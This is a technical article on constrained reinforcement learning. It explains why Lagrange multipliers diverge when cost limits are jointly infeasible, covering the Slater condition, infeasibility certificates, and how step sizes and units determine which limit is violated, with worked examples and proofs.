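# Infeasible cost limits and diverging Lagrange multipliers in constrained reinforcement learning

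## Cost limits, Lagrange multipliers and joint infeasibility

In reinforcement learning, an agent such as a robot controller or a language model takes actions, receives a numerical reward and adjusts its behaviour to collect more of it. Constrained reinforcement learning also requires certain measured quantities, such as collisions or energy use, to stay below limits that a designer has set. Most methods enforce each limit with a penalty whose weight rises for as long as the agent exceeds the limit. This works if some behaviour satisfies all the limits. But designers can unknowingly set a combination of limits that no behaviour satisfies, and then the weights never settle.

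### The constrained problem

A policy π is the rule by which the agent picks its actions. It is usually a neural network that turns the current situation into a probability for each action. The expected return J_R(π) is the average total reward the policy earns in an episode. Each cost is counted separately from the reward, and J_Ci(π) is the average total of cost i in an episode under π. The designer sets a limit d_i for each cost, and the violation is J_Ci(π) − d_i, which is positive when the policy is over the limit.

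Together these make up a constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP, the standard model of the field:

maximise J_R(π) subject to J_Ci(π) ≤ d_i for every i.

A cost limit differs from a second objective because safety requirements saturate, meaning that lowering a cost that is already under its limit brings no further benefit. *An Empirical Study of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues, 2025) repeats this observation about saturation from earlier work. The limits also apply to average costs, so a policy can meet them all and still have an episode with a high cost.

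An agent that makes a single decision, between actions A and B, is enough to show most of what follows. Its policy is the probability p of choosing A. Action A earns a reward of 2 and incurs one unit of cost 1. Action B earns no reward and incurs one unit of cost 2. Hence J_R = 2p, J_C1 = p and J_C2 = 1 − p. Suppose first that only cost 1 has a limit, d_1 = 0.3. The best policy is then p = 0.3, with a return of 0.6. This policy has to randomise, which is common in CMDPs but never necessary in ordinary reinforcement learning.

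### Why not a fixed penalty?

The simplest way to keep a cost down is to multiply it by a fixed weight w and subtract it from the reward. In the example, the agent would maximise 2p − wp. If w is below 2, the best choice is p = 1, which is far over the limit. If w is above 2, the best choice is p = 0, which earns no reward. At w = 2 every p scores the same, so no weight singles out p = 0.3. Tran, Huynh and colleagues (2026) therefore warn in *Last-Iterate Guarantees for Online Reinforcement Learning in Structured Constrained MDPs* against confusing a CMDP with the unconstrained problem that a fixed weight produces.

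In realistic tasks, a workable weight may exist but take many training runs to find. In *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Roy, Girgis and colleagues (2022) trained a simulated agent to reach a goal under up to three requirements: look at a marker 90% of the time, stay off forbidden terrain 99% of the time, and avoid running out of energy 99% of the time. They tried seven fixed weights for each requirement. When the first requirement was the only one, all seven runs satisfied it. With two requirements, only 2 of 49 runs met both and did well at the task. With three, none of the 343 runs met them all and did well. A finer grid might have included a good combination, but it would have required many more runs.

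Weights also transfer badly between robots. In *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization*, Tessler, Mankowitz and Mannor (2018) trained six simulated robots to keep average motor torque under 25%. With a fixed weight of 0.1, Swimmer averaged 32.8%, while HalfCheetah averaged 13.9% and earned about zero reward. When training adjusted the weight instead, all six robots finished no more than two percentage points above the limit, and HalfCheetah kept about half of its unconstrained reward.

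The main attraction of constrained methods is that the designer sets the limit and training finds the penalty weight. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019) explains this with a self-driving car that earns money for each trip and pays a fine for each collision. If the fine is fixed, reckless driving may be profitable when trips earn enough. In the constrained version, the designer chooses an acceptable collision rate, and training raises the fine until the car meets that rate.

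Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, also argue for stated limits on grounds of accountability. A penalty weight converts between the units of reward and cost and has no meaning on its own, so a developer can lower it and call the change routine tuning. If the developer instead states a limit, others can check it and see when it is loosened. They concede that a fixed penalty suits a quantity that someone merely wants to reduce, with no threshold that matters. The threshold d_i is an input to the mathematics, and how to choose it is a separate question.

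### The Lagrangian and one round of training

The adjustable weight on cost i is its Lagrange multiplier, λ_i, which is never negative. The multipliers join reward and costs in a single function, the Lagrangian:

L(π, λ) = J_R(π) − Σ λ_i (J_Ci(π) − d_i).

Training searches for the policy that maximises L and the multipliers that minimise it. If a policy exceeds limit i, raising λ_i lowers L without bound, so that policy cannot be the solution. If a policy meets every limit, L is smallest when the penalty terms are zero, which leaves only the reward. The search therefore has the same solution as the constrained problem.

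Each multiplier moves by the multiplier update, also known as dual ascent:

λ_i ← max(0, λ_i + η_i (J_Ci(π) − d_i)).

The step size η_i sets how fast the multiplier moves. A violation raises the multiplier in proportion to the size of the violation, slack under the limit lowers it, and the max keeps it from going negative.

A primal-dual method alternates this update with improvements to the policy. OmniSafe's *Lagrangian Methods*, the documentation of an open-source library for safe reinforcement learning, describes one implementation. In each round, the program runs the current policy for a batch of episodes and updates the multiplier from the average cost per episode. It then updates the policy, favouring actions that score well on reward minus λ times cost. The library divides this combined score by 1 + λ so that the weights on reward and cost sum to one, which is called multiplier normalisation.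 With λ = 9, reward has a tenth of the total weight. Tessler and colleagues update the multiplier more slowly than the policy, so that the policy has time to respond to each new penalty.

In the small example, the single limit is still d_1 = 0.3, λ_1 starts at 0, and η_1 = 0.1. In each round, the agent switches to the best p for the current multiplier.

In the first round the penalty is zero, so p = 1. The violation is 0.7 and λ_1 rises to 0.07. The policy does not change in the second round, since A's reward still exceeds its penalty, and λ_1 rises by another 0.07. After 29 rounds λ_1 is 2.03. The penalty for A now exceeds its reward, so p drops to 0 and λ_1 starts to fall by 0.03 a round. From then on λ_1 stays near 2 and p switches between 0 and 1, with p = 1 in three rounds out of ten. The average of p over those rounds is 0.3, which is the correct answer, although p is not 0.3 in any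 single round.

Real methods change the policy in smaller steps, but they can oscillate in the same way. Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs*, show this on a very similar problem with two actions and a constraint. They note that guarantees for primal-dual methods typically cover a mixture of all the policies from training, not the final policy, which is the one people deploy. Like Tran and colleagues, they add terms to the Lagrangian to damp the oscillations and prove guarantees for the final policy. However, Spoor and colleagues found that the plain update without these terms matched or beat the best fixed multiplier across four navigation tasks, even though it oscillated.

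### Three reasons for an unmet limit

Suppose a training log shows an average cost above its limit and a multiplier still climbing. At least three different situations produce that picture.

The policy may not have met the limit yet. In the example, the agent is over the limit for the first 29 rounds even though nothing is wrong. With η_1 = 0.001, it stays over for 2,858 rounds, so a run stopped at round 2,000 would show only a violation and a rising multiplier. Ramirez and colleagues saw this with a classifier that had to give one class an average predicted probability of at least 70%. Of the 20 step sizes they tried, 15 reached the target. The five smallest missed it because the multiplier grew too slowly for the training budget. Training for longer or using a larger step size fixes this problem.

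A limit may also be impossible to meet even with every other limit removed. In the example, d_1 = −0.1 would be such a limit, because a probability cannot be negative. Roy and colleagues built such a case on purpose by requiring their agent never to touch the ground. More training cannot solve this problem; only changing the limit or the task can. Under the standard update, the multiplier goes to infinity, as *Feasible Actor-Critic* (2021) shows for a method with a separate multiplier in each state.

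The remaining situation needs at least two limits. Suppose cost 2 also has a limit, with d_1 = d_2 = 0.3. Each limit is easy to meet alone. The second requires p ≥ 0.7, and the reward already favours p = 1, while the first requires p ≤ 0.3. No value of p satisfies both. The two costs always sum to 1 and the limits sum to 0.6, so the violations sum to 0.4 under every policy, and lowering one cost raises the other by the same amount. Such limits are jointly infeasible, meaning that some policy meets each limit but no policy meets them all. The multipliers then have no finite solution to converge to, a point that *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (2019) makes about infeasible problems in general.

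Constraints can conflict and still be jointly feasible. *Gradient Shaping for Multi-Constraint Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023) defines conflicting constraints as ones that push the policy in opposing directions, such as lane-keeping and a low-speed rule in a driving task, and adds that they are not inherently a problem. The small agent's two costs are as opposed as they can be, yet with both limits at 0.6, any p between 0.4 and 0.6 satisfies them. The infeasible version has the same costs and differs only in the limits the designer set.

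Ramirez and colleagues remark that a multiplier that never stops growing often indicates a constraint that cannot be satisfied, and call this a useful diagnostic. It is weak evidence on its own. Every run is finite, so slow growth towards a solution can look like endless growth, and the curve of one multiplier doesn't show whether its own limit is impossible or only conflicts with another limit. Training with one limit at a time helps with the second problem. If each limit holds in its own run but the combined run keeps failing, joint infeasibility becomes the most likely explanation, although the learning algorithm may have missed a policy that satisfies all the limits.

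### The Slater condition

Theorists mostly exclude impossible limits at the outset. The Slater condition is the assumption that some policy meets every limit with room to spare. Formally, there are a policy π′ and a number ξ > 0 such that

J_Ci(π′) ≤ d_i − ξ for every i.

The number ξ is the Slater margin. One and the same policy must leave this room under all the limits, so a separate solution for each limit does not count. (Many papers put a floor under a benefit where this definition puts a ceiling on a cost. Flipping the sign turns one into the other.)

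In the two-limit example, the best candidate for π′ is p = 0.5. When both limits are 0.6, it leaves a margin of 0.1 on each, so the Slater condition holds. When both are 0.3, it exceeds each limit by 0.2, and every other p exceeds one of them by more. When both are 0.5, p = 0.5 meets both limits exactly, so the problem has a solution, but the Slater condition fails because there is no margin.

What the margin buys is a bound on the multipliers. Let V be the best return of any policy that meets the limits. Under strong duality, the result that the constrained problem and its Lagrangian version have the same value, no policy scores above V on the Lagrangian at the optimal multipliers. The Slater policy scores at least J_R(π′) + ξ Σ λ_i there, since each of its violations is −ξ or lower. Therefore

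Σ λ_i ≤ (V − J_R(π′)) / ξ.

With both limits at 0.6, V is 1.2 and J_R(π′) is 1, so the multipliers sum to at most 2. The solution is λ_1 = 2, λ_2 = 0. With both limits at 0.5, the multipliers are no longer bounded. The pair (2, 0) is still a solution, but so are (102, 100) and every other nonnegative pair with λ_1 − λ_2 = 2.

Algorithms use the bound to cap the multipliers. Tran and colleagues state it as H/ξ, where H is the number of steps in an episode and the reward per step is at most 1, and set their cap at or above this value. Lu and colleagues also compute their cap from the margin, which they describe as the width of the region of feasible policies and a measure of how hard the problem is. *Learning Weakly Communicating Average-Reward CMDPs* (2026) assumes that the learner knows the margin in advance, but not the policy that achieves it.

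Most convergence theorems for constrained reinforcement learning depend on this assumption. Lu and colleagues use it in all their main theorems. *Lagrangian or Lyapunov?* (2026) lists it among the standard conditions of primal-dual optimisation, and *Learning Deterministic Policies with Policy Gradients in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2025) describes it as commonly required in the field. Assumptions used in its place tend to exclude impossible limits too. For instance, Tessler and colleagues assume that every local minimum of the expected cost satisfies the limit.

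The most relevant exception is *Beyond Slater's Condition in Online CMDPs with Stochastic and Adversarial Constraints*, in which Stradi, Chiefari and colleagues (2025) study a learner whose costs vary at random from episode to episode. They prove, without the Slater condition, that over T episodes both its total violation and its regret, the reward it loses compared with the best fixed policy, grow only about as fast as the square root of T. This covers the borderline case where both limits are 0.5. But the result is narrower than the title suggests, because the policy they compare against must itself meet the limits on average, and no policy does when both limits are 0.3.

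## Proof that multipliers grow without bound when the limits conflict

A short proof shows that the multipliers grow without bound when the limits are jointly infeasible, and gives the speed of growth. The lack of a finite solution does not prove this by itself, because the multipliers could in principle fluctuate within a fixed range forever, as λ_1 does around 2 in the example with a single limit. The proof assumes a finite number of states and actions, exact cost measurements and the plain multiplier update, but nothing about how the agent learns.

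### A weighted sum that no policy can bring to zero

Let v_i(π) = J_Ci(π) − d_i be the violation of limit i under policy π, and let v(π) be the list of all the violations. The first step is to show that the achievable lists form a convex set, meaning that every point on the line segment between two achievable lists is also achievable. Given any two policies, the agent can toss a weighted coin before each episode to decide which to follow. Its expected costs are then the weighted average of the two policies' costs, so changing the coin's weighting gives every point on the segment between their violation lists.

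The standard alternative to the coin is to describe a policy by its occupancy measure, as Hong and Tewari (2024) do in *A Primal-Dual Algorithm for Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Linear MDPs*. The occupancy measure is the share of time, with later steps discounted, that the agent spends taking each action in each state. Expected costs are linear in these shares. The shares must satisfy linear equations that balance the flow into and out of each state, and any shares that do so belong to some ordinary policy. The achievable lists of expected costs therefore form a closed, bounded, convex set. The problem is still not convex in the policy's own parameters, as Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2023) stress in *Convergence and Sample Complexity of Natural Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods*.

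The second step finds a weighted sum of violations that stays positive under every policy. Let v⁺(π) be the list v(π) with its negative entries replaced by zero. Its length is zero exactly when π meets every limit. If the limits are jointly infeasible, the length is positive for every policy, and because the set is closed and bounded, some policy π* makes it as small as possible. Take w = v⁺(π*) as the weights. They are non-negative and at least one is positive. Then, for every policy π,

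w·v(π) ≥ δ, where δ = ‖w‖² > 0.

Here w·v(π) means Σ w_i v_i(π), and w·v(π*) equals ‖w‖². The inequality holds because if some π had a smaller weighted sum than π*, mixing a little of it into π* would shorten v⁺, which is impossible because π* already has the shortest one. Geometrically, the hyperplane w·v = δ has all the achievable lists on one side or on the plane itself, and all the acceptable ones strictly on the other side.

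In the two-limit example with d_1 = d_2 = 0.3, the violations are p − 0.3 and 0.7 − p. The shortest v⁺ is (0.2, 0.2), at p = 0.5. This gives equal weights, and only their ratio matters, so we can use w = (1, 1). The violations sum to 0.4 for every p, so δ = 0.4 with these weights.

### Growth at every update

The rest takes two lines. The multiplier update sets λ_i to max(0, λ_i + ηv_i), which is never less than λ_i + ηv_i. Multiplying by w_i and adding up over the limits gives

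w·λ(new) ≥ w·λ(old) + η w·v(π) ≥ w·λ(old) + ηδ.

So the weighted sum of the multipliers rises by at least ηδ at every update, and raising negative multipliers to zero can only increase it. Starting from zero, the sum is at least ηδT after T updates. Because the costs are bounded, no multiplier can grow faster than linearly, so the sum grows in proportion to the number of updates.

The argument uses only one fact about the policy, that w·v(π) ≥ δ, and this holds for every policy. A better learning algorithm, a larger network, or longer training between updates therefore can't prevent the growth. If the limits have different step sizes η_i, the same argument works with weights w_i/η_i, although the step sizes then affect how the violation is divided between the limits.

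If the step sizes have an infinite sum, shrinking them over time slows the growth but doesn't stop it. With steps η_t, the guaranteed total is δ Σ η_t. In the example, after 1,000 rounds the guaranteed total is about 2.5 with steps of 0.1/√t and 0.3 with steps of 0.1/t, but both totals grow without bound. *Lagrangian or Lyapunov?* uses a constant step of β/√K for a run of K episodes, which would guarantee growth to δβ√K by the end of the run if the limits were infeasible. Steps with a finite sum, such as 0.1/t², make the multipliers level off, but they would do the same in a feasible problem, possibly before the multipliers had reached the right values.

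In the full example, η = 0.1 and both multipliers start at zero. The agent prefers A whenever λ_1 − λ_2 is below 2. The first 29 rounds go as they did with a single limit, with λ_1 reaching 2.03 while λ_2 stays at zero. The agent then switches to B, which lowers λ_1 by 0.03 and raises λ_2 by 0.07. The difference falls to 1.93, so the agent switches back to A. From then on it alternates between A and B, and each pair of rounds adds 0.04 to both multipliers.

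| Rounds | λ_1 | λ_2 | Reward's share of the total weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 | 2.03 | 0 | 33% |
| 1,000 | 21.40 | 19.47 | 2.4% |
| 10,000 | 201.40 | 199.47 | 0.25% |

The last column is 1/(1 + λ_1 + λ_2), the weight on reward under multiplier normalisation. With only one limit, the oscillation had no such trend, because each switch to B undid the increase from the rounds on A.

Some sets of costs cannot conflict in this way. *Online Resource Allocation With General Constraints* (2026) contrasts budget limits with more general constraints. A buyer with several budgets can always decline to spend, which helps with every budget at once. Once the multipliers are large enough, the algorithm stops spending and the multipliers come down again. General constraints can push decisions in opposing directions, and there may be no action that helps with all of them. The two-action agent has no such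 action because it can avoid one cost only by incurring the other.

A cap on the multipliers, such as the preset λ_max in *Coordination Graphs for Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), stops their growth and guarantees that reward keeps some minimum share of the weight. The cap does not address the violation, and its value is another setting that can affect which limit the policy violates.

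### How growth turns into a loss of reward learning

Large multipliers do not by themselves make an agent ignore reward. In round 1,000 the penalties on A and B are about 21.4 and 19.5, roughly ten times the reward for A. But the agent's choice depends on the difference between the penalties, which is still close to 2, so reward still determines it. In general, an exact optimiser with very large multipliers in the direction of w first picks the policies with the lowest w-weighted cost, then chooses among them by reward, even if reward has only a tiny weight.

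A neural network only approximates these scores. Suppose action A comes in two versions with the same cost, one earning 2 and the other 1.9. An exact optimiser picks the better version whenever it chooses A, but a network has to learn the difference from estimated scores. In round 1,000 the two scores are −19.4 and −19.5, a gap of about 0.5%. By round 10,000 they are −199.4 and −199.5, and the gap is 0.05%. If the network's errors are around 1% of the score it is predicting, it stops being able to tell the versions apart well before round 1,000.

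Sampling noise has the same effect. Suppose the measured cost of an episode has a standard deviation of 0.5, and the agent averages over 100 episodes. The average then has a standard error of 0.05. Multiplying by λ_1 = 21.4 gives a standard error of 1.07 in the penalised score, more than ten times the difference in reward between the two versions. To keep this error constant, the number of episodes per batch would have to grow with the square of the multiplier.

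The growth also interferes with training. Without normalisation, the gradient of the penalty term grows along with the multipliers, so a learning rate that suited the first rounds produces ever larger policy updates. Normalisation keeps the updates at a reasonable size by shrinking the reward term, to 0.024 of its original strength in round 1,000. Lowering the learning rate also shrinks the reward term. Neither method changes the ratio of reward signal to penalty noise.

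Using a single critic, a network that predicts future totals, for reward and penalties combined creates a further problem, because its targets grow with the multipliers and never settle. Separate critics for reward and cost avoid this. *Feasible Actor-Critic* uses them and multiplies by λ only when it updates the policy, and *Coordination Graphs for Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* also keeps the two predictions separate. Separate critics protect the reward estimate, but they do less to protect its influence on the policy, which still learns from the mixture of reward and penalties.

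No theorem supports this part of the argument, which relies on reasoning about mechanisms. How quickly reward learning fades depends on the noise, the batch size and the network. It might not fade much where the costs tie exactly and the estimates are good.

### Limits that are only just feasible

If a Slater policy π′ satisfies every cost limit with a margin of at least ξ > 0, the optimal multipliers sum to at most (V − J_R(π′))/ξ. The numerator is the difference in return between the best permitted policy and π′.

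The same argument also covers multipliers that are merely close to optimal, which is useful because training rarely reaches the optimum. Let D(λ) be the highest value of the Lagrangian L(π, λ) over all policies. The optimal multipliers are those that make D as small as possible, and any multipliers with D(λ) ≤ a satisfy

Σ λ_i ≤ (a − J_R(π′)) / ξ.

Ding and colleagues prove this form for a single constraint.

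If the limits can be met with a margin, D eventually rises in every direction, so it has a minimum at finite multipliers. If the limits are infeasible, D decreases without bound along w. In the example with both limits at 0.3, D = 0.6 − 0.4t along λ = (2 + t, t), and training keeps moving down this slope indefinitely. With both limits at 0.5, the edge of feasibility, D is constant along the same line, so arbitrarily large pairs of multipliers are solutions.

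The bound is only an upper bound, so the multipliers need not grow as ξ approaches zero. If both limits in the example are 0.5 + ξ, the best policy is p = 0.5 + ξ and the multipliers are 2 and 0, however small ξ is. The reward gap is 2ξ, which shrinks in proportion to the margin, so the bound stays at 2. Looser versions of the bound replace the reward gap with the whole range of possible returns. Hong and Tewari, whose returns lie between 0 and 1, prove a bound of 1/ξ for several constraints. In the example the range is 2, so at ξ = 0.001 the corresponding bound is 2,000, a thousand times the true value.

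The same holds for any finite problem with a tabular policy, which stores a separate probability for each action in each state. Such a problem is a linear program, with a linear objective and linear constraints, so its best return is a piecewise linear function of the limits with finitely many pieces. The multipliers (shadow prices) are the slopes of those pieces, and because there are finitely many slopes, one of them is the largest. Finite multipliers therefore exist right up to the edge of feasibility, though at the edge much larger ones may be equally valid.

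Haeser, Hinder and Ye (2019), in *On the behavior of Lagrange multipliers*, illustrate this with the constraints x ≤ 1 and x ≥ 1. Only x = 1 satisfies both, with no margin, and any two equal non-negative multipliers are valid. The multipliers returned depend on the solver. On a version with the constraints loosened by 10⁻⁸, the widely used solver IPOPT produced a multiplier of 10,000 in its fourth iteration and 9 in the next, while an algorithm that reduced its constraint violations more gradually never produced one above 1.5.

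A policy with a KL penalty behaves differently. The penalty charges the agent for moving away from a reference policy, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and is common in training language models. The best policy then chooses each action with probability proportional to

π_ref(a) · exp((reward − λ · cost) / β),

where π_ref is the reference policy and β is the strength of the penalty. For any finite λ, every action that the reference policy uses keeps some probability, including the costly ones. The policy reaches its lowest possible cost only in the limit as λ goes to infinity.

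In the single-limit version of the example, with β = 1 and a reference policy that picks A half the time, the required multiplier is 2 + ln((1 − d_1)/d_1). It is 4.2 for d_1 = 0.1, 6.6 for 0.01 and 8.9 for 0.001, and no finite multiplier works for d_1 = 0. The multiplier therefore diverges as d_1 approaches 0, but only logarithmically, which is far slower than 1/ξ. *A Dual Approach to Constrained Markov Decision Processes with Entropy Regularization* (2021) analyses the closely related case of a bonus for randomness. It also assumes a Slater margin, so its guarantees do not cover the case where that margin is zero.

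A small margin ξ can also increase the number of samples needed for learning, even when the multipliers stay moderate. *Primal-Dual Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* (Buckley, Papathanasiou and Spanopoulos, 2025) studies an agent that has to estimate its environment from samples. If the final policy must meet every limit exactly, the number of samples that suffices in the paper's analysis grows as 1/ξ², so halving the margin quadruples it. If small violations are acceptable, the number no longer depends on ξ, because the algorithm first loosens the limits slightly, which creates a margin. Some policy must still meet the original limits.

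Ding and colleagues call the assumption of a margin mild because designers usually know some policy that satisfies it. Hong and Tewari call it mild because anyone who knows that a problem is feasible can loosen the limits a little. *A Primal-Dual Approach to Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2021) describes it as trivially true in many practical problems. These arguments are reasonable when a designer starts from a working policy, but much weaker when several people set the limits separately, since then nobody may know a policy that meets them all. Results from outside reinforcement learning also suggest some caution. Haeser and colleagues found unbounded sets of multipliers, which indicate a missing margin, in 64 of the 95 problems in NETLIB, a standard collection of linear programs.

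### The direction of growth as a certificate of infeasibility

Anyone who has the weights w can use them to show that no policy meets all the limits, without checking each policy. In linear programming, such weights are called a certificate of infeasibility, and Farkas' lemma guarantees that every infeasible linear program has one.

*Infeasibility detection with primal-dual hybrid gradient for large-scale linear programming* (Applegate, Díaz and colleagues, 2021) analyzes an algorithm that alternates between updating the variables and the multipliers, much as constrained reinforcement learning does, but extrapolates each change in the variables before updating the multipliers. The paper proves that if the constraints are infeasible, the multipliers go to infinity at a linear rate along a fixed direction, and that this direction is a certificate of infeasibility.

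One of their examples asks for two numbers x_0 and x_1 that satisfy

x_0 + 2x_1 ≤ 2, 3x_0 + x_1 ≤ 2 and x_0 + x_1 ≥ 2.

Any two of these constraints are compatible, but the weights (2, 1, 5) prove that all three conflict. Twice the first plus the second gives 5(x_0 + x_1) ≤ 6, while five times the third gives 5(x_0 + x_1) ≥ 10. When Applegate and colleagues ran their algorithm on this problem, the multipliers diverged while the variables x converged. By the theorem, this happens whenever the constraints are infeasible but the dual problem, the one for the multipliers, is feasible. A finite CMDP with impossible limits meets both conditions, because bounded rewards always leave the dual feasible. Under their algorithm, a policy that has stopped changing therefore does not show that the limits are compatible.

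They extract the direction in three ways: from the latest change in the multipliers, from the multipliers divided by the number of iterations k, and from a running average. The errors of the second and third shrink in proportion to 1/k. The first can become much more accurate once the algorithm has identified which constraints matter, but on some problems that identification takes too long to be useful. They recommend checking all three periodically, since the extra computation is negligible.

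The theorem covers their algorithm on linear programs, not the plain multiplier update. But in the two-action example, the ratio of λ_1 to λ_2 under the plain update also approaches that of the certificate, whose weights are equal. The ratio is 1.10 after 1,000 rounds and 1.01 after 10,000.

This suggests a way to test for a conflict when multipliers climb during training. The test drops the reward and trains an agent only to minimise a weighted sum of the costs, using the ratio of the multipliers as candidate weights. In the example, the lowest possible value of J_C1 + J_C2 is 1, while the limits allow 0.6, which proves the conflict. The proof needs the true minimum, which an exact solver can find for a small problem. A neural agent may not find the true minimum, so its failure to reach 0.6 is evidence of a conflict but not proof.

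### States with no safe policy

*Feasible Actor-Critic* applies the idea to individual states. It limits the expected future cost from each possible starting state, rather than setting one limit on the average cost, and a neural network outputs a multiplier λ(s) for each state s. From some states, no policy can meet the limit. For example, a car that can brake at 5 metres per second squared needs 40 metres to stop from 20 metres per second, so no policy can avoid a collision with an obstacle 30 metres ahead.

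In such a state the cost exceeds the limit under every policy, so the update is always positive, and *Feasible Actor-Critic* concludes that λ(s) goes to infinity. This is the earlier proof with a single constraint, where w has one entry. Strictly, the argument needs the violation to stay above some fixed δ > 0, because positive updates that shrink quickly enough can have a finite sum. The argument also assumes that each state's λ(s) can change independently, but the network shares its parameters across states, so an update for one state can change the multiplier of another.

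The method uses this result as a diagnostic. A multiplier of zero indicates that the state is safely inside the feasible region, a finite positive one that it is on the boundary, and an infinite one that no policy is safe. In two simulated navigation tasks, any multiplier above 2 counted as infinite, a threshold based on the scale of the tasks' rewards and costs. In one episode the multiplier rose above 2 when moving blocks obstructed the agent, which turned and waited, and fell again once the blocks had moved away. The threshold does not apply generally, because in the two-action example 2 is the correct multiplier for a feasible limit.

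In principle, separate multipliers also confine the growth to the states that cause it. In one of the two tasks, the method with separate multipliers exceeded the permitted rate of dangerous actions in 3 of 100 test episodes, compared with 52 for a standard method with a single multiplier. Its average return was slightly lower than the standard method's (17.1 against 18.8). The two methods also enforce different constraints, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of infeasible states. *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions* (2025) has since used state-wise multipliers on physical robots to limit how far the policy departs from human corrections in each state.

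### Neural policies and noisy cost estimates

The proof carries over to neural networks when no policy at all can meet the limits. The inequality w·v(π) ≥ δ then holds for every policy, including those the network can represent, so the multipliers still grow without bound.

The proof does not apply when the limits are feasible in general but out of reach for the particular network. Suppose that the agent in the example can't randomise and must always choose A or always choose B, and that both limits are 0.6. Each choice breaks one limit by 0.4, so no available policy meets both. Yet the multipliers stay near 2 and 0 while the agent switches between its two policies, because the update responds to the average of those policies over time, and a mixture of them would meet the limits. The available costs no longer form a convex set, and no hyperplane separates them from the limits. A network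 can therefore violate some limit in every round while its multipliers stay bounded. Multipliers also climb when a policy that meets the limits exists, for as long as training fails to find it.

Random noise in the cost estimates is a smaller problem, as long as the estimates are right on average. Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise in w·v. Over T updates the noise adds up to about ησ√T, while the guaranteed growth is ηδT, so growth dominates after roughly (σ/δ)² updates. With σ = 0.5, this takes about two updates when δ = 0.4, but about 625 when both limits are 0.49 and δ is 0.02. In the second case the multipliers also rise by only 0.002 per update, so a slight conflict is hard to distinguish from slow convergence.

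At the exact edge of feasibility, noise can make the multipliers grow even though the limits don't conflict. When both limits are 0.5, nothing pulls the sum of the multipliers back down, so independent errors in the two costs make it wander, and the floor at zero limits how far it can fall. The sum tends to grow like √T, more slowly than when the limits conflict but still without bound.

Systematic errors are more serious. If a cost critic underestimates the weighted violations by more than δ, the multipliers can settle even though no policy can meet all the limits, and the run will look successful in the log. If the critic overestimates every cost by more than the Slater margin, every policy appears to break some limit, and the multipliers diverge even though the agent could have met the limits.

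## Which limit gives way: the role of units and step sizes

When the limits conflict, the multipliers grow whatever the agent does, but this does not determine which limit the agent breaks or by how much. In the two-action example with both limits at 0.3, the violations always sum to 0.4. The agent could meet limit 1 and exceed limit 2 by 0.4, do the reverse, or split the excess between them. The plain multiplier update leads to one particular split, which a designer can calculate in advance for convex problems using the multipliers' step sizes and the units of the costs. The split does not depend on how much anyone minds each violation.

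### The least-squares compromise

As training continues, the agent's average violations approach the ones that minimise

Σ η_i × violation_i²,

where the sum covers only the limits that the agent exceeds. This is a derivation from standard results in optimisation. It assumes that in each round the agent switches to the best policy for the current multipliers.

Suppose the multipliers start at zero and the floor at zero never comes into play. After T rounds, λ_i equals η_i T v̄_i, where v̄_i is the average violation of limit i so far. The agent's next policy therefore maximises

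J_R(π) − T Σ η_i v̄_i J_Ci(π).

The reward term is bounded and the cost term grows with T, so for large T the agent in effect minimises Σ η_i v̄_i v_i(π). The coefficients η_i v̄_i are the partial derivatives of the weighted sum of squares ½ Σ η_i v̄_i². In each round, the agent therefore picks the policy whose violations minimise the linear approximation to this sum at the current average, and the average moves a fraction 1/(T + 1) of the way towards those violations.

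This is the Frank–Wolfe algorithm, which minimises a convex function over a bounded convex set by repeatedly moving toward the point in the set that minimises the function's current linear approximation. The achievable violations form a convex set, so the algorithm cannot get stuck in a local minimum. The floor at zero has only one effect, which is to remove limits with lasting slack from the sum. *Duality between subgradient and conditional gradient methods* (2012) proves a general equivalence between Frank–Wolfe methods and subgradient methods, which include the multiplier update.

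The closest published statement of the result appears to be in *Fairness in overloaded parallel queues* (Chan, Armony and Bambos, 2010), which studies systems such as hospitals and call centres during long periods when more work arrives than the staff can handle. A scheduling rule called MaxWeight multiplies each queue's backlog by a fixed weight and serves the combination of queues with the largest total. The paper proves that the backlogs then grow in fixed proportions, whatever the order of arrivals, and that the growth rates minimise a weighted sum of their squares.

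A multiplier divided by its step size behaves like the backlog of a queue, where the constraint violation corresponds to arrivals minus service. The step sizes correspond to the weights in MaxWeight scheduling. The queueing model has no reward, but if the reward is bounded, this difference stops mattering once the multipliers are large enough.

A second argument for the result also covers the policy of each individual round. The multiplier update is gradient descent on D(λ), the highest value of the Lagrangian for given multipliers, and D has no lower bound when the limits are infeasible. Sakabe (2026), in *Nesterov's Accelerated Gradient for Unbounded Convex Functions Finds the Minimum-Norm Point*, proves that gradient descent on a smooth convex function with no lower bound diverges in a fixed direction, while its gradient converges to the shortest one available. *Gradient descent for unbounded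 convex functions on Hadamard manifolds* (2024) had shown that the length of the gradient approaches its minimum, and Sakabe adds that the squared error shrinks in proportion to 1/k after k steps.

The gradient of D is the list of violations with the signs reversed, so the shortest gradient gives the smallest sum of squared violations. If the step sizes η_i are unequal, substituting λ_i = √η_i μ_i gives an update for μ_i with step size 1 and gradient entries −√η_i v_i, so the shortest gradient gives the smallest weighted sum Σ η_i v_i².

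Sakabe's theorem requires D to be smooth, and D is not smooth where two policies tie for best. Lu and colleagues remove the ties by adding a bonus for randomness, and a KL penalty also removes them. The theorem also doesn't include the floor that keeps multipliers from going below zero, but in the example the floor has no effect once both multipliers are positive and rising. With a KL penalty of strength 1 and a reference policy that picks A half the time, p settles at 0.5 while both multipliers keep rising by 0.02 a round.

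### One task, three outcomes

In the example, the agent keeps switching between A and B only while the penalty on A exceeds the penalty on B by about 2, so the two penalties must grow at the same average rate. This requires η_1 v_1 = η_2 v_2, which together with v_1 + v_2 = 0.4 determines both violations.

| Setting | Average p | Violation of limit 1 | Violation of limit 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal step sizes | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
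| η_1 four times η_2 | 0.38 | 0.08 | 0.32 |
| Equal step sizes, cost 1 in units ten times finer | 0.304 | 0.004 | 0.396 |

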